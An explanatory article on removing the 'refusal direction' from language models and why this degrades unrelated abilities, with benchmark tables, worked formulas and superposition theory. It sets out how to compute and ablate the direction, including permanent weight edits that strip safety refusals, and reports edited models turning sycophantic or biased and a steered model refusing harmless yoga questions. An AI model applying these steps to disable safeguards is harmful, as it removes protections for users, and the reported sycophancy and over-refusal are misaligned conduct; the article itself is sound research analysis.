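# Why removing one behavioral direction degrades unrelated capabilities in language models

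## What does it mean to remove a behavioral direction?

Directional ablation changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Some behaviors depend heavily on a single direction in the space of those numbers and mostly disappear when researchers delete that direction. The best-studied case is refusal. Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, and deleting one direction can stop them from doing so.

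The same deletion sometimes makes a model worse at tasks that seem unrelated to refusal, such as school arithmetic. The damage is often too small to distinguish from noise, but it occasionally reaches several percentage points on a test. It matters to anyone who edits models this way, and it is also a clue to how models store the features that safety training relies on. If a "refusal" direction represented only refusal, and nothing else depended on it, deleting it should leave other capabilities intact.

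### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The models discussed here are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A last matrix converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

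The way layers pass on their results is important for ablation. Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something, and adds the result back in rather than replacing the vector. The running vector that all layers read from and add to, one per token, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and, at any depth, is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

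Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. But the stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that use it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and they have to pass information to neurons in later layers through the stream.

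The individual numbers in the stream have no special status. If you rotate the whole space and rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, the model behaves identically. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single coordinates.

### Features as directions

A direction is a vector of length one. An activation's component on a direction is how far the activation extends along it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features of their input (the language of a text, its sentiment, the gender of a noun) as directions, and that a larger component means more of the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which all produce high values for features like furriness and pointy ears, so their activations land near each other. A single activation has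 components of different sizes on thousands of directions at once.

The linear representation hypothesis is false in its strong form, which covers all features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, which covers only some features, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in the network, one feature and one dataset. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified which squares held black or white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when researchers used the labels "my piece" and "your piece"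 instead.

The survey also distinguishes between information being present in a model's activations and the model using that information, which people often confuse. A classifier that can read a feature off the activations shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the activations, for example by ablating a direction, and see whether the output changes as expected. Even then, a changed output shows only that the model was using something along the direction, which may not be the feature the researchers named it after.

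A change along one feature direction leaves the other features alone only if their directions are perpendicular to it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that perpendicularity is "rarely perfect", so deleting one feature can also change others.

### Estimating a direction and deleting it

The usual way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

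r = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. Averaging removes much of the variation among prompts within a set and keeps the systematic differences between the sets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this simple method.

Directional ablation then sets the component along r̂ to zero:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

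Here x is an activation, and r̂ᵀx is its component along r̂, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The formula subtracts that amount of r̂ from x.

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions. Let the average activation be (4, 1, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now take a new prompt with activation x = (2, 3, 6):

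- Its component along r̂ is 0.6×2 + 0×3 + 0.8×6 = 6.
- Six times r̂ is (3.6, 0, 4.8).
- Subtracting gives x' = (−1.6, 3, 1.2), whose component along r̂ is 0.

Removing a direction can also change other features whose directions overlap with it. If a later layer reads a feature from the second coordinate, the value is 3 both before and after the removal. If it reads a feature from the third coordinate, the value drops from 6 to 1.2, even though the removal wasn't aimed at that feature. The loss of 4.8 is the overlap between the two directions (0.8) times the component removed (6). Typical overlaps in real models are far smaller than 0.8, because their residual streams have thousands of dimensions and randomly chosen directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular.

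In the example, the average harmless prompt also has a component of 1.4 along r̂, compared with 6.4 for the average harmful prompt. Ablation sets both to zero, so it shifts harmless prompts away from their usual value too. A variant called affine ablation instead sets the component to its average on harmless prompts, here 1.4.

One can make the same deletion permanent by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. The residual stream is a sum, and if no term in a sum has any component along r̂, the total has none either. Each term that a layer contributes has the form Wt, where W is a weight matrix and t is whatever the layer has computed internally. Removing the r̂ part of that term gives

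Wt − r̂r̂ᵀWt = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

so replacing W with W − r̂r̂ᵀW has the same effect as correcting the layer's output every time the model runs. Do this for everything that writes to the stream, and the direction never appears in it. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, and measurements of damage on one apply to the other.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made this technique well known. The paper extracts one difference-in-means direction from each of 13 open chat models in the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

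The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but they refused far fewer after the direction was ablated. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The researchers kept both scores because either can mislead. When they asked an edited model for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

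Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, which is much stronger evidence that the direction affects refusal than a correlation would be. Removing it does more than block certain words, since an edited Llama 3 model could still write a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to repeat one.

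Arditi and colleagues use the term "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and say that its meaning remains unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no neat interpretation. Base models, which have not yet had chat training, do not refuse harmful requests. Yet in the four base models they examined, activations on harmful prompts already aligned with the direction much more than activations on harmless prompts did. This would fit a direction that originally tracked something like harmfulness and that safety training later used to trigger refusal.

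For each model, the researchers started with one candidate direction for every combination of layer and token position they examined, then discarded those whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Removing a difference-in-means direction chosen without this filter could therefore do more damage than removing the ones they report. They present their work as proof that such a direction exists, not as a study of how best to find one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, have since found several directions that control refusal within a single model.

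The edited models scored about as well as the originals on all but a few standard tests of other abilities. How reassuring this is depends on what the tests can detect.

### How researchers measure damage

Much of what we know about the weaknesses of these measures comes from work on model compression, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely or discarding some of them. Compression is a different edit from removing a direction, but both raise the question of what else changed in the model.

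Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, is the most common measure, but it can stay nearly the same when the model behaves quite differently. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression usually changed overall accuracy by 2% or less, while often 5% or more of the answers switched between right and wrong, and in some cases over 13%. The switches nearly cancel because models tend to be less confident on questions they get wrong, so a disturbance changes those answers more often, and on a four-option question a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

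Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity is based on an average, better predictions on some tokens can hide worse predictions on others. The result also depends on the text. Arditi and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on several kinds of text. After ablation, the loss of their larger Gemma model fell slightly on general web text, from 5.975 to 5.963, but rose from 0.201 to 0.228 on responses that the unedited model had written. Testing only on web text would have missed this increase.

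KL divergence compares the edited model's next-token probabilities with the original's. If the original gives each possible next token a probability p and the edited model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens. Researchers average this over many positions, and changes in opposite directions cannot cancel because the divergence is never negative. But its size does not reliably show whether the most likely token has changed. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If their probabilities go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence is about 0.037 and the most likely token stays the same. If they go from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52, the divergence is about 0.003, less than a tenth as large, but the most likely token changes.

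*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared KL divergence with the number of changed token choices in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. For copies of the same model tested on the same text, KL divergence almost always ranked them correctly by how many choices had changed. Across different models and texts, it ranked about 11% of pairs in the wrong order. KL divergence also doesn't measure how small changes build up over a long answer or how changed choices affect accuracy. At the same divergence on the same set of math problems, one way of discarding weights lowered a model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while another raised it by 4.8. Felicio expects the regularities to carry over to edits that disturb a model's outputs roughly like random noise, but deleting one carefully chosen direction may well not be such an edit.

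The remaining option is to let the model write freely and have a person or another model grade the result. This comes closest to what users experience, and it can catch rambling or ignored instructions that a multiple-choice test would miss. But the grades are coarse. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the score fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 out of ten after heavy compression. When they read the answers themselves, they found clear deterioration. The compressed model often failed to follow instructions, such as to open a story with a given sentence. Some smaller compressed models outscored their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. They acknowledge that their own reading was subjective too.

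Each of these measures needs a random-direction control to distinguish the damage caused by removing a particular direction from the damage caused by removing any direction. In this control, researchers apply the same deletion to a randomly chosen direction and compare the damage.

### Four candidate explanations

When removing a direction does degrade other abilities, there are four main possible causes, and more than one may apply to the same model. First, a layer may store so many features that their directions overlap, so deleting one weakens others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) argues that a layer can in theory hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, which would require such overlap. Second, the direction may mix refusal with other differences between the two sets of prompts. This would help explain why Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the damage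 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 40% on average with a direction trained to limit side effects. Third, setting a component to zero can give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, even if the direction is well chosen. Fourth, the damaged ability may rely on some of the same computation as refusal. Arditi and colleagues suggest this for TruthfulQA, whose questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble those that chat models refuse.

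## Which abilities get worse, and by how much?

Removing a refusal direction barely changes most models' scores on short tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Scores fall more consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and can fall considerably more for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Some of the largest changes are in behavior rather than ability, such as how readily a model agrees with users.

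### Standard tests on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited versions of their 13 chat models on six standard tests. The table shows the change in percentage points on five of them. It omits the sixth, a 400-question sample of a larger benchmark, because the sample is too small to show changes of a point or two. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, ARC of grade-school science questions, and GSM8K of grade-school math problems that take several steps. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

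| Model | MMLU | ARC | WinoGrande | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −5.4 |
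| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

Except on TruthfulQA, most scores changed by less than a point. Arditi and colleagues checked whether each edited model's score lay within the 99% confidence interval around the original's, and only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had scores outside it. This test could miss a small real loss, because the interval allows for luck in the choice of questions, which affects both versions of a model alike when they answer the same ones. Ten of the 13 models scored lower on GSM8K after the edit, but without Qwen 7B the average loss was only 0.3 points, the same as on MMLU and ARC.

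Qwen 7B is the clearest exception. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, a net loss of about one in eight of the problems it could solve before, and it lost 2.0 points on MMLU. The next smaller and next larger Qwen models each lost a point or less on GSM8K, so model family doesn't predict the damage. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande but nothing on GSM8K. The editing method can matter as much as the model. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) found that a 9-billion-parameter Yi model lost 18.81 points on GSM8K after one kind of edit, while two other kinds changed its score by about 1.5 points at most.

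Every model got worse on TruthfulQA, by an average of 3.2 points. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and the loss reached 5.9 points in Yi 6B. Within each of the five families, smaller models lost more. TruthfulQA's questions come close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss, so this loss may not be an unrelated side effect in the way that a loss in arithmetic is.

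All these figures are net changes, so they could hide the kind of answer switching that Dutta and colleagues found in compressed models.

The loss figures that Arditi and colleagues report, which measure how poorly a model predicts a text, are more sensitive. On general web text, loss rose in seven models and fell in six, roughly what one would expect if the edit did nothing. On responses that the unedited model had written, it rose in all 13. Part of that rise is expected, because the original model wrote text to which it gave high probability, and almost any change to the model lowers that probability. But the rise varied a lot between models. It was largest in Yi 34B, where loss went from 0.191 to 0.259, so the typical probability the model gave to each token fell from 83% to 77%. The next largest rises were in Gemma 2B and Qwen 7B. The two models that lost ability on the standard tests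 are therefore among the three whose predictions changed most on this text.

The test scores may not carry over exactly to normal chats, because Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's practice of giving the questions without the markers that usually separate a user's message from the model's reply.

### Long chains of thought

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) repeats the ablation experiment on four open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two are small models trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The others are Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper tests all four on AIME 2025, a difficult high-school math competition; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BBEH Mini, a selection of hard reasoning tasks.

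Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. A 20% fall of this kind lowers a score from 60% to 48%, so these losses are far larger than most of those in the table above.

None of the 12 results is strong evidence by itself. For example, AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The overall pattern is harder to explain by chance. If the edit had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of the 12 would fall about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the 12 results are independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the three tests of each model share one edit.

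Editing can also stop a model from finishing its answers. The researchers gave four models 24 harmful requests that they all normally refuse. Before any edit, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 2.4% of its generations within the token limit. After one of the two edits, it failed to finish 39.9%, and some of its chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. In the other three models, neither edit pushed the figure above 2.7%.

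The 39.9% figure comes from harmful requests, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary problems. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated one direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the chain of thought. Deleting the end-of-prompt direction left 39.9% of answers unfinished. Deleting the chain-of-thought direction, which they used for the benchmarks, left only 4.1% unfinished. Unfinished answers therefore probably don't explain most of the benchmark losses, although hard math problems may need longer chains of thought than these requests did.

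### Changes in conduct

A model can keep its test scores and still behave differently. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark to measure this. They steered three chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and scored them before and after on 18 datasets. The datasets fall into nine groups:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a demographic group
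- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- answers that contradict a text the model has just read
- answers that contain invented facts
- social behaviors, such as flattery
- reasoning
- honesty about facts and about the user's opinions
- moral and political judgment

Siu and colleagues call the side effects of steering entanglement, which they define as

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

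The average covers all datasets outside the group that the intervention targets. Suppose an intervention leaves three such datasets unchanged and lowers the score on a fourth by 20 points. The average change is 5 points, but the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10, because squaring gives extra weight to large changes. Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements count as much as losses, and a model can have high entanglement without having become worse.

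Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% whichever behavior the researchers steered. Entanglement was higher for social behaviors and for moral and political judgment, exceeding 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reaching about 5% in the other two models.

Those figures cover attempts to reduce bias and invented facts as well as to remove refusal. When Siu and colleagues removed refusal, two social behaviors worsened most consistently. The edited models were more sycophantic, meaning they agreed uncritically with the user, and they tried more often to prolong conversations unnecessarily. The researchers used GPT-4o, another language model, to score both behaviors. Social behaviors were also the most sensitive group in two smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

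Other effects depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B became much more explicitly biased and much worse at picking the morally right answer in short dilemmas, while Qwen 2.5 7B changed little on either. The largest drop in a moral-judgment score was 26%. Removing refusal does not necessarily make a model more toxic or less moral in other respects.

The low figure for reasoning needs some caution because it averages five steering methods, some of which barely suppressed refusal and so had less chance to do damage. The models also had to answer immediately, within 64 tokens, so the benchmark could not have detected the kind of loss that Yamaguchi and colleagues found. Siu and colleagues separately tested long inputs and saw little change, but that test did not require long answers.

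*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for side effects on a task unrelated to refusal, whereas sycophancy and moral judgment are at least close to it in subject. "Abliteration" is a popular name for editing a model's weights to remove a refusal direction. Each model read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. Fafuła compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions that a community developer had edited, and collected 21,600 bets on 60 companies over 18 weeks. The original models never refused to bet, so the edit had no refusals to remove in this task.

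The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła calculated these intervals by resampling the 18 weeks. Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decision. This result is more tentative, because Fafuła finalized the word list only after collecting data.

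Other effects differed between the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma, a tiny but consistent change, and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. When choosing how far ahead to look, the original Qwen chose one week about 95% of the time and the edited version about 55%, while both versions of Gemma almost always chose one week.

The models still followed instructions well. Every answer was in the required format, and Qwen met the other requirements as reliably as before. The edited Gemma was a little worse at one of them, which was to name an event that would change its mind. It gave a concrete price or level in 85% of its answers, down from 95%.

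The shift toward optimism would not have been clear from accuracy alone. None of the models predicted prices better than a coin flip. On the large companies, the edited Gemma was more accurate than the original in weeks when the market rose and less accurate in weeks when it fell, as one would expect from a model that predicts rises more often. The same change could therefore have looked like an improvement or like damage, depending on the period tested.

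These results come from one developer's edits, which can include unrelated changes. Fafuła had to discard a full run of the edited Gemma because its download included an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions. The figures above come from a rerun with the correct template.

### Why do the studies disagree about ability?

Yamaguchi and colleagues found substantial losses in ability where the other two teams found very little. Their experiments differ in several ways at once:

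| Study | Models | Answers | How the researchers screened directions | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | Multiple choice or a short calculation | Small change in predictions on harmless prompts | Mostly under 1 point, except on TruthfulQA |
| Siu and colleagues | 3 chat models | At most 64 tokens | Small change in predictions on harmless prompts | Under 2% on reasoning |
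| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 4 reasoning models | Long chains of thought | Coherent, complete outputs | Typically 5–30% lower in relative terms |

One possible reason is the length of the answers, since a model that answers with a single letter has few chances to make a mistake. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a test of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions, with at most four tokens per answer. Deleting the refusal direction changed five of the six scores by less than a point and the sixth by 2.1 points, while deleting a random direction changed none by more than 0.6 points.

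Both this test and Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment included Qwen3-8B. Its four-token MMLU score rose by 0.7 points, while at least one of its three scores on the long reasoning tests fell. This fits the idea that length matters, but the two experiments also used different questions and different methods of estimating the direction.

The GSM8K results are mixed evidence on whether the length of the answer matters. GSM8K problems call for written working, while MMLU and ARC only require choosing an option. Excluding Qwen 7B, Arditi and colleagues' models lost an average of 0.3 points on each of the three benchmarks. If length matters, a few lines of arithmetic may be too short to show it. But the two largest losses in chat models described above, 6.3 and 18.81 points, were both on GSM8K.

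Long answers could be more fragile because the risk of error accumulates with each step. Suppose an edit adds a 0.01% chance, at each step, of an error from which the model never recovers. The chance of completing n steps without such an error is 0.9999ⁿ. The edit would ruin 0.04% of four-step answers, which no benchmark would detect, but 2% of 200-step answers and about 18% of 2,000-step answers. A model that used to solve 60% of problems requiring 2,000 steps would solve about 49% after the edit.

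This calculation is only an illustration, because the 0.01% is an invented number. It also assumes that every step carries the same risk and that no error can be repaired, whereas reasoning models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. With 2,000 steps, any error rate between about 0.003% and 0.02% would produce a relative loss between 5 and 30%, so the result's match with the range that Yamaguchi and colleagues observed doesn't count as evidence. A better test would check whether a single edited model loses more on problems that need longer solutions, after accounting for those problems usually being harder.

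Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in chat models. This is plausible for GPT-OSS-20B, because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought. But the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 have no documented safety training of their own, and each also did worse on at least one test.

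The existing results can't separate the effects of model type and answer length, because the reasoning models also wrote the long answers. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a chain of thought, so testing it both ways on the same questions, with the same direction deleted, would show how much of the loss depends on length.

Finally, the researchers chose their directions differently. Arditi and colleagues limited side effects by rejecting directions that changed the model's outputs on harmless prompts too much, as measured by KL divergence. Siu and colleagues used the same filter, and when they dropped it, entanglement often more than doubled. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead chose the layer whose direction best suppressed refusal while leaving most outputs coherent and complete. Their check would detect a model that gets stuck in a loop, but not one that reasons fluently and makes more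 mistakes.

A direction can pass the KL filter and still damage the model. The filter measures only the model's predictions for the first token of its reply, so it can miss errors that appear hundreds of tokens later. Among the directions that Arditi and colleagues kept, those for Llama 2 13B (0.092) and Gemma 7B (0.091) had the highest divergence, yet neither model lost as much as a point on MMLU, ARC, WinoGrande or GSM8K. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B did lose ability, although their divergence was lower, at 0.069 each. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, studied 42 edited versions of current models and their predecessors. Changes in their average scores on five ability tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points and had no clear relation to first-token divergence.

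## Could crowded representations explain the damage?

Crowding alone should cause very little damage. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so deleting one direction changes how later layers read some of the others. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, crowding forces only a tiny overlap. Deleting a direction does serious harm only if it overlaps strongly with the features an ability depends on, and crowding doesn't explain why it would.

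### Why networks store more features than they have dimensions

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A language model would benefit from tracking far more features than that, from individual famous people to whether a clause is about music. Most of these features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that sparsity can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions, a phenomenon the paper calls superposition.

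They used networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network had to compress a list of feature values f into a shorter list h and then rebuild the original:

h = Wf

f' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. The list b holds adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The researchers made some features more important by penalizing errors on them more heavily, and varied how often the features were active.

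One network had five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

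*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses the smallest possible case to show why sharing a dimension causes few errors when features are sparse. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and share one dimension, h. The network writes +1 to h for A and −1 for B, and a later layer reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are active, in which case +1 and −1 cancel and the layer misses both. That happens on only one input in 10,000, whereas a network that stored A alone would miss B on one input in 100. Sharing remains better than storing A alone until each feature is active on half of all inputs.

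The ReLU is essential. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give a loss of roughly this form:

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled by how strongly the network stores it, and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The right-hand sum is the penalty for interference between features, and it grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. A ReLU can make it worthwhile because it sets negative interference to zero, so that interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active. With a negative constant in b, the ReLU can also remove small positive interference.

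Interference does harm when several overlapping features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read each feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, so the layer can't distinguish that state from one in which all three are absent.

In the toy networks, less important features began sharing dimensions while the most important ones still had their own. This might mean that abilities a language model uses constantly are better protected than rarely used ones. But Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" which of their findings carry over to real networks.

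### How deleting one direction changes another feature

A later layer reads a feature by computing w·x, where x is the activation and w is the unit vector it reads along. Ablation replaces x with x' = x − r̂(r̂·x), so the reading becomes

w·x' = w·x − (w·r̂)(r̂·x)

Deleting r̂ therefore changes the reading by −(w·r̂)(r̂·x). Because w and r̂ both have length one, w·r̂ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The reading doesn't change if either factor is zero, and it changes a lot only if w and r̂ overlap substantially and the activation has a large component along r̂.

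It helps to separate what deletion takes from the refusal feature and what it takes from the other feature. Write c for the overlap w·r̂, and suppose the activation contains the other feature with strength s and the refusal direction with strength a, so that x = sw + ar̂. The component along r̂ is then a + cs, and the change in the reading is

−c(a + cs) = −ca − c²s

The amount ca is interference that the refusal direction was adding to the reading of the other feature. The amount c²s is the part of the other feature that lay along r̂.

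If a prompt doesn't activate the refusal direction at all, a is zero and deletion weakens the feature by only c²s, which is 4% of its strength when the overlap is 0.2. Overlap with refusal therefore doesn't explain damage to arithmetic well unless activations on arithmetic problems also have a sizable component along r̂. They may, since the average activation can have a constant offset along a direction even on harmless prompts.

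The formula also shows that an overlap can be almost harmless until someone deletes a direction. In the example, features A and B share one dimension and their overlap is −1. The ReLU normally discards the negative interference, but deleting A's direction also erases B completely because c² is 1.

### How much overlap does crowding cause?

Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with about 8 billion parameters. Two random directions then have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Deleting one direction removes on average 1/4096, or about 0.024%, of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector.

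For an activation with another feature at strength 1 and the refusal direction at strength 10, the table shows a later layer's input along w before and after deleting r̂.

| Overlap between w and r̂ | Reading before | Reading after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1/64 | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.96 | −2.04 |

At the typical overlap of 1/64, the change is small even though the refusal direction is ten times as strong as the feature. The model probably has to tolerate errors of that size anyway. If 100 other features of strength 1 were active in random directions, their combined interference would typically change the reading by √100/64, also about 0.16.

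At an overlap of 0.2, deletion changes the reading by twice the feature's true strength. That strength is 1, and deletion brings the reading much closer to that, to 0.96. This would help a later layer whose computation depends on the true strength. Deletion does harm if training has adapted the layer to the interference, for instance by setting a threshold that works only when the extra 2 units are present.

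Extreme crowding doesn't make the typical overlap any larger. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, if d directions of length one share m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

and some arrangements achieve this minimum. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum corresponds to an overlap just under 1/64. Adding more features brings it closer to 1/64 but never above. Random directions are therefore already about as well separated, on average, as a very crowded space permits.

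Chance would produce a few larger overlaps, but none as large as 0.2. Among a million random directions, the one closest to r̂ or its opposite would typically have an overlap of about 0.08, and its reading in the example above would change by about 0.8. An overlap of 0.2 is almost 13 times the typical overlap between random directions, and the probability of finding even one that large by chance is effectively zero. If the refusal direction does overlap that much with a feature used for arithmetic, something other than a shortage of dimensions must be responsible.

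The strengths of 1 and 10 are illustrative. The change in the reading is proportional to the component along r̂, so at an overlap of 1/64, that component would have to reach 64 to change the reading by one unit. Random overlaps alone could therefore cause some damage in a model that has a very large component along its refusal direction on ordinary prompts.

### What happens when the deleted direction is random?

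If a model were so full that losing any direction harmed it, deleting a random one should also lower its scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* included a random direction as a control in its four-token MMLU test. The table gives each unedited model's score in percent and the change in percentage points after each deletion.

| Model | Unedited score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
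|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Deleting a random direction changed scores by an average of 0.3 points, raising them in five models and lowering them in one, which looks like noise. In the five models other than Qwen3 32B, deleting the refusal direction changed scores by a similar average of 0.4 points, usually upward, so there is no damage to explain in those models on this test.

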